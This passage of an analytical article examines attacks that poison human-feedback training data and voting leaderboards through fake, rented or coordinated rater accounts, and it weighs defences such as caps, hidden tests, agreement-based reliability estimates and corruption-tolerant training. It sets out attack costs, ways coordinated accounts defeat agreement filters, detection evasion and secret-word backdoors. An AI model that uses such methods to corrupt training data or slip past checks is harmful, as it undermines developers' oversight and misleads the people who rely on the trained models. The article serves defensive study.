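Suppose a developer collects 100,000 comparisons, an attack needs 5% of them, and no account may give more than 20. The attacker has to supply 5,000 comparisons, which takes 250 accounts. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* gives a general formula for the cost:

$$\text{cost} = \left\lceil \frac{N}{m} \right\rceil c_{\text{account}} + N\,c_{\text{action}} + c_{\text{preparation}}$$

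Here $N$ is the number of actions the attacker needs, $m$ is the cap per account, and the other terms are the costs of an account, an action and any preparation. If the work is cheap, the cost of the attack depends mainly on the price of an accepted account.

| What the attacker buys | Price each | Price of 250 |
|---|---|---|
| A text-message check passed in the UK | $0.10 | $25 |
| The same in the United States | $0.26 | $65 |
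| The same in Japan | $4.93 | $1,233 |
| An account with an AI-training company (one seller's asking price) | $70 | $17,500 |

The first three prices come from the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* and are averages over many platforms in the year to July 2025. Purchased checks often fail. The researchers found that fake American Facebook accounts worked 21% of the time with one big supplier and over 90% with another. Even at a 21% success rate, with the buyer paying for every failure, 250 American accounts would cost only about $310.

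The last price comes from AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers*, an investigation of the black market in accounts at Outlier and similar companies. Outlier, part of the data company Scale AI, hires people worldwide to train AI models and asks them for photo ID, tax details and a local phone number. The seller took the reporters' $70, demanded more and never delivered, so $17,500 for 250 accounts is a rough guide at best. Another dealer said he prepared ten false accounts a day, which would make 250 in 25 days.

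People in Europe or North America open many of these accounts under their real identities, and workers in poorer countries do the work for a share of the pay. A worker in Kenya told the reporters that a Canadian owner gave him 50%. The workers hide their location with residential proxies, which route their traffic through a home connection in the right country. The ID check, like Google's postcard, verifies an account only at the time of the check, so it doesn't show who is using the account a month later.

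An attacker may even make money from this. A fake locksmith earns nothing from a mailbox until a customer calls, but a feedback company pays its raters, so a saboteur could collect wages while poisoning the data. The seller claimed that his account earned $35 an hour, enough to recover the $70 in two hours. None of the people AlgorithmWatch describes seems to have wanted to corrupt a model, but a saboteur could use the same market. The market also extends beyond Outlier. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes people trading worker IDs for Amazon's Mechanical Turk on Facebook.

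AI agents make the work cheaper too. *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate* (Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in which nine agents completed a whole survey. The most expensive cost $1.81 a run, and three that ran on the researchers' own computer cost only electricity. If rating 20 comparisons costs about as much as completing that survey, an agent could do all the work in the example for at most about $450.

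An agent still needs an account, so cheap agents make verification more important. Agents can't pass every check yet. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) cites a test in which 98% of people on the research platform Prolific passed a video attention check, compared with 17% of agents. That check would not stop a person working on a rented account.

### What a cap can do

Without a cap, one account could supply all 5,000 false comparisons. With a cap of 20 per account, the developer needs at least 5,000 raters, and the attacker has to control 5% of them. But nobody has ruled out that 250 false comparisons would be enough however large the dataset. In that case, the attacker would need only 13 accounts, which would cost about $900 at the seller's price.

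The study of Chatbot Arena suggests setting a site's cap on votes per user by how much honest users vote, for instance at their median. Half of the honest users would then reach the cap. For paid raters, a low cap also means recruiting and training more people, then letting them go just as they become good at the job.

It also leaves little evidence about each rater. If the developer in the example sends every comparison to three people, its 100,000 judgements cover about 33,000 different comparisons. Only about one pair of raters in 125 would have judged the same comparison. With so little overlap, the developer could hardly tell which raters were unreliable or working together.

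### Hidden test questions

Developers can give raters something in common by mixing in test questions, which are comparisons whose right answer the developer already knows. Someone who clicks at random has about a 1% chance of getting at least nine out of ten right.

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes a large preference dataset collected this way. Attention tests made up 9.4% of the tasks in the training phase. At that rate, a rater who did only 20 comparisons would see about two tests, and someone clicking at random would pass both a quarter of the time. The team removed more than 350 raters who had failed several quality or performance checks, and later asked for written reasons for 28% of the judgements.

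Good test questions are hard to write for preferences. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) notes that honest raters differ, so most comparisons have no right answer. According to *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025), often more than 20% of the choices in real preference datasets are noise. The developer therefore has to test raters on easy cases, which a saboteur will answer correctly. Rando and Tramèr's dishonest rater would fail only if a test happened to contain the secret word. Tests are more likely to catch raters who plant opinions, because a developer can include answers spoiled by irrelevant praise for well-known brands.

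The tests also have to stay secret. TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* reports that Scale AI kept project documents in public Google Docs, including at least seven confidential instruction manuals for work on Google's models. A saboteur who has read one of these manuals knows what a conscientious rater would choose.

Even so, tests make an attack harder by forcing the attacker to answer some comparisons honestly. If the attacker could risk only five false answers in each account's 20 comparisons, they would need 1,000 accounts instead of 250 to submit as many false answers.

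### Estimating reliability from agreement

A developer can also estimate each rater's reliability without knowing any right answers. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) recounts that in 1979 the statisticians Dawid and Skene proposed a method for working out patients' "true response" from several recorded answers. *Towards Good Practices for Efficiently Annotating Large-Scale Image Classification Datasets* (2021) explains that the method alternates between using the raters' reliabilities to estimate the right answers and using those answers to re-estimate the reliabilities.

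Suppose Rosa, Sam and Tom each judge the same ten comparisons. All three agree on three of them. Rosa is outvoted on one, Sam on two and Tom on four. One round of a simplified version, in which each rater has a single reliability and both answers are equally likely beforehand, works like this:

1. Take the majority's choice as the provisional answer to each comparison.
2. Count how often each rater matches it. Rosa scores 90%, Sam 80% and Tom 60%.
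3. Convert each score $p$ into odds, $p/(1-p)$. Rosa's are 9, Sam's 4 and Tom's 1.5.
4. Re-estimate each answer by multiplying the odds of the raters on each side. Where Rosa disagreed with the other two, her side has 9 and theirs has 4 × 1.5 = 6, so her answer is now the likelier one, at 9/15 or 60%.
5. Re-estimate the reliabilities, counting each answer by its probability. Rosa falls slightly to 89%, Sam to 76% and Tom to 50%, no better than a coin toss.

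The rounds repeat until the numbers stop changing. The full method gives each rater a confusion matrix, a table of how often they give each label when a particular label is correct. This can reveal, for example, a rater who recognises harmful answers but also objects to many harmless ones. *Doubly Robust Crowdsourcing* (2019) explains that once the reliabilities are known, the method amounts to a weighted vote.

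Now suppose one attacker runs both Sam's and Tom's accounts. They answer seven ordinary comparisons correctly, as Rosa does, and choose the false answer to three about Coca-Cola. The majority is wrong on those three, so Sam and Tom score 100% and Rosa, the only honest rater, scores 70%. The next step then treats the false answers as certain, and more rounds don't change the result.

It fails because it assumes that raters make mistakes independently once the true answer is fixed, an assumption that *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) states explicitly. Payment schemes can have the same weakness. *Toward Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) simulates one that pays people for being close to their group's median. Such a scheme would pay coordinated raters well for agreeing on biased answers, and the paper acknowledges that such agreement is possible.

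Assigning raters at random makes it harder for the attacker's accounts to end up on the same comparison. If a share $s$ of the raters is dishonest and each comparison goes to three people, the chance that at least two of them are dishonest is

$$3s^2 - 2s^3.$$

With 250 dishonest raters among 5,000, the attacker would win 0.7% of the comparisons. Winning 5% would take nearly 680 dishonest raters. These figures assume that the honest raters agree. If two honest raters disagree, a single dishonest third rater decides the result. Even 0.7% of 33,000 comparisons is about 240, though the attacker could not choose which ones.

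### Honest people who disagree

Filters based on agreement also remove honest raters with unusual opinions. Suppose 500 of 5,000 honest raters find a type of joke offensive, and a filter removes 300 of them for disagreeing with the majority. The share who object falls from 10% to about 4%, and the model learns that almost nobody minds. The removed raters may be the ones who understand why the joke is hurtful.

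*Balancing Quality and Variation* (Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues, 2025) tested three agreement-based filters on two datasets that still included answers from known spammers. Spammers made up 19 of the 123 people who judged the safety of chatbot conversations in one dataset, and 40 of the 207 workers in the other. The filters did best when they removed fewer than 5% of the raters. When they removed more, every filter moved the average rating further from the honest raters' average. A filter that stopped at 5% would leave at least two-thirds of the spammers, even if it never removed an honest rater.

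Most spammers gave answers that looked like everyone else's. The few who stood out tended to give the same answer again and again, whereas many filters look for people who answer at random. Honest raters were often more varied than spammers, so a filter that treats variation as a bad sign can easily remove the wrong people. (These were people trying to get paid for little effort. A deliberate saboteur would presumably be harder still to distinguish.)

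Filtering can change the data a great deal. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found that removing highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on whether something was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. It also moved average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. They argue that many of the removed answers never expressed a real preference, in which case removing them is an improvement. But a developer who treats disagreement with the majority as a sign of inconsistency will remove real preferences too.

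Developers have made different choices about how much disagreement to allow among raters. *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that OpenAI selected raters who agreed with one another 76% of the time when training GPT-3, while Anthropic's raters agreed only 63% of the time. In its 2022 work, Anthropic did not select for agreement and banned only a few people whose work was very poor, according to *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026). *Omni-Reward* (2025) dropped 15% of its samples because the raters could not agree. Dropping such samples makes sense when a written criterion decides which answer is better, but less so for questions of taste or morals, where the disagreement may be what the data should record.

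### Raters who ask a chatbot

Raters can make the same mistakes without conspiring. If several of them ask the same chatbot which answer is better, they will agree with each other, and the Dawid–Skene method will rate them as reliable.

The best measurement of how often crowd workers use AI for their submissions comes from Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*. They matched ChatGPT histories donated by 408 Prolific workers with 712,930 of their submissions. ChatGPT had helped with only 1% of the submissions, although 68% of the workers had used it at least once. 21 workers accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions, and without them the rate would have been 0.4%.

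More than half of the AI-assisted submissions included a choice, a rating or an exact answer, the kinds of answer that make up human-feedback data. Prolific's detector for AI help covers only open-ended questions. Researchers approved 99.6% of the assisted submissions, about the same as for unassisted ones. They approved all 60 assisted submissions for which the instructions visibly banned AI and the payment decision was known. Sehgal and colleagues recommend judging workers on their record across many studies, since a few people produce most of the assisted submissions.

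The 1% figure may be too low for AI training because it leaves out other chatbots and comes from research studies on one of the better platforms. Futurism describes internal Scale AI documents about a project to train Google's models in 2023 and 2024. Contributors flooded the project with gibberish, false information and AI-generated reasoning, and in many cases still got paid.

Researchers are not very good at spotting AI answers. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 155 researchers, 100 of whom had collected written answers from online workers. Of those 100, 44 had noticed AI-written answers, mostly from the style or an unusually fast finish. About 39% of the 44 had rejected submissions, and the same share had blocked workers. Someone who writes fluently and quickly without AI could lose pay on the same evidence.

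Several checks together work better than any one alone. Google's reCAPTCHA flagged two of Rilla and colleagues' nine agents on every run, and logging pasted text exposed two others. A hidden instruction caught all the agents that used an open-source browser tool. No check caught all nine reliably. The agents differed most clearly from people in their written answers, which supports asking raters for written reasons.

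Asking people whether they used AI gave mixed results. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) found the question surprisingly effective, but only one of Rilla and colleagues' agents regularly said it was an AI. Westwood's *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (2025) describes an agent that passed 99.8% of quality checks over 6,000 trials.

### Closer checks on sensitive subjects

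Google restricts edits to polling places and asked locksmiths for extra proof. A feedback company could likewise reserve prompts about elections, medicines or dangerous chemicals for raters it knows well. That restriction would have helped against Rando and Tramèr's rater, who could succeed with less poisoned data by concentrating on prompts about murder. A company could also stop raters from judging answers to prompts they wrote themselves, which would make it harder to plant a secret word. No published experiment has tested either measure against an attacker, so the case for them rests on analogy with maps.

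Choosing who rates sensitive prompts is itself a risk, because whoever chooses can steer the model. In an example from *Feedback Gerrymandering* (Liu, Guo and Conitzer, 2026), Alice is stricter than Bob about health, and Bob is stricter than Alice about politics. Giving Alice the health answers to rate and Bob the political ones produces more "unsafe" verdicts than the reverse, although both are honest and do the same amount of work.

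Liu and colleagues tested this with real judgements of chatbot safety, using each person's past ratings to decide which items to give them. In one experiment, the trained model flagged 72% of new items as unsafe, compared with 16% when the assignment ignored past ratings. In another, the rate rose only from 0% to 5%. In a third, about hazards in traffic videos, the researchers could move the average score by about 3.5 points out of 100 in either direction.

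Checking accounts would not detect this, because every account is genuine. In the video experiment, making some assignments by a rule that ignored past ratings reduced the manipulator's influence. A feedback company could therefore vet a large group of raters for sensitive subjects and assign prompts among them at random.

### Accounts that change, connect or surge

An approved account can change hands, just as an approved restaurant listing can turn into a locksmith's. A feedback company could ask for a new live video when an account's device, location or working hours suddenly change. Honest people also travel and buy new phones, so asking for a video is better than suspending them. But an owner who shares the wages with the person using the account might well agree to appear on camera.

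Most of the evidence on monitoring raters' behaviour comes from Chatbot Arena, and it compares voters with one another, not with their own past behaviour. In simulations by Min and colleagues, suspending people who kept casting the same kind of vote removed 80% of the benefit of a crude attack. A statistical test for unusual voting caught more varied attacks, but when the attacker made about 20% of the votes look normal, detection fell to 20% and the attacker lost less than 15% of the improvement in ranking.

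If a test like that caught 20% of the 250 dishonest accounts in the example and wrongly flagged 1% of the 4,750 honest ones, it would flag 50 dishonest accounts and about 48 honest ones. Chatbot Arena could make imitation harder by publishing slightly altered rankings, so that anyone who copied them would stand out, but this would make the rankings less useful to everyone else.

The site could also reject previously used prompts. The study of its defences estimates that this would add about $2.20 to each action, because the attacker would have to train a new program to recognise the models' answers. That comes to about $450,000 for the 206,000 comparisons needed to lift Claude 3.5 Sonnet to first place. But Min and colleagues' programs could also recognise models from their answers to new prompts, so an attacker could probably avoid most of this cost.

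The graph proposed for Waze linked phones that had been near each other on the road, but raters never meet. A feedback company would have to link accounts through shared devices, internet connections or payment details instead. These links would expose a careless person with 250 accounts, but not a ring in which every account has its own owner, bank details and residential proxy. They would also connect honest couples who share a laptop. Some evidence suggests that companies can find such rings. A man who said he managed a team of workers complained to AlgorithmWatch that Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts, and he could not work out how. Forty accounts would supply only 800 of the 5,000 comparisons in the example.

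A developer can pause or set aside feedback when an unusual number of clicks arrive about one subject, as Google now does with reviews. A pause harms a developer less than a restaurant, because no customer is waiting to read the clicks. But a patient attacker can avoid triggering one by spreading 5,000 false comparisons over 100 days, which adds only 50 a day. No published test shows how well pauses work on feedback.

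**Delayed use.** Arena waits for at least 1,000 votes before it lists a model. If it collected the votes before the model's release, it marks the score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. A developer could hold feedback for longer and delete all of an account's contributions whenever it banned the account. Deleting them is easier than correcting a web crawl, provided the developer records which account gave each judgement. But the delay helps only if somebody looks for bad raters in the meantime, and the approval rates on Prolific suggest that people often don't.

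### Training that tolerates some false answers

Some researchers accept that false judgements will get through, and try to limit their effect on training. Ni and Lai (2026), in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, propose a method that weights each comparison according to how uncertain the reward estimate is. They prove that the total loss, compared with the best possible behaviour, is at most about

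$$\frac{d}{\kappa}\sqrt{\frac{K}{\alpha}} + \frac{dC}{\kappa\alpha},$$

leaving out smaller terms. Here $K$ is the number of training rounds, $C$ measures the corruption, $d$ is the number of features that determine the reward, and $\kappa$ depends on how clearly people's choices reflect it. The method tries to do well in the worst share $\alpha$ of outcomes, not just on average.

The first term is the ordinary loss from learning with limited data, and the second is the damage from false answers. Dividing by $K$ gives the average loss per round. Both terms of this average shrink as honest data accumulates if the attacker can supply only a fixed number of false answers, but the second stays the same however much data the developer collects if the attacker keeps up a fixed share. Caution, which means a lower $\alpha$, also increases the damage. Lowering $\alpha$ from 100% to 5% makes the second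 term 20 times as large, but the first only about 4.5 times as large.

*Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (2026) covers several agents that learn from a dataset in which an attacker has corrupted a share $\varepsilon$ of the preferences. For one version of its method, the guaranteed limit on the error grows with $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, so reducing the corrupted share from 4% to 1% would only halve the limit.

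These guarantees cover average or total performance, so a model could meet one and still be controlled by a secret word. In Ni and Lai's experiments, their method had less total loss under four kinds of attack than a version without the weighting, but neither method has yet been shown to protect a commercial chatbot.

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) studies training rules under which no rater gains by lying about their preferences. This property is defined for one rater acting alone, so it doesn't cover someone with 250 accounts. It also doesn't protect against a rater who sincerely wants the model to give harmful answers, because that rater can do damage by reporting their real preferences.

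### Which defences to adopt

| Defence | Evidence for feedback | Main weakness | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costly verification | Market prices for accounts; agents failed a video check | Rented identities, and wages that repay the attacker | Adopt, and repeat it during the work |
| Caps per account | Cost calculations for Chatbot Arena | Weak if a few hundred judgements are enough; little evidence about each rater | Adopt, but not so low that nobody can assess a rater |
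| Hidden test questions | Routine use in large datasets | A saboteur passes the easy ones | Adopt against carelessness; add tests on likely targets |
| Agreement between raters | Tests on known spammers | Coordinated raters win and honest minorities lose | Use to choose whom to check; remove very few people automatically |
| Closer checks on sensitive subjects | Analogy only | Whoever assigns the raters can steer the model | Adopt, with random assignment among vetted raters |
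| Re-checks after changes | Analogy, plus simulations of unusual voting | Attackers can mix in normal behaviour | Ask for new proof before suspending anyone |
| Graph of linked accounts | One ring's complaint that Outlier had blocked it | Rented accounts have separate owners | Use as a reason to investigate |
| Pauses during spikes | Analogy only | Patient attackers cause no spike | Adopt, since waiting is cheap |
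| Delayed use and deletion | Arena's waiting rules, untested against attack | Useless if nobody checks during the delay | Adopt, and record which account gave each judgement |
| Training that tolerates corruption | Proofs and small experiments | Guarantees do not rule out a backdoor | Keep as a last layer |
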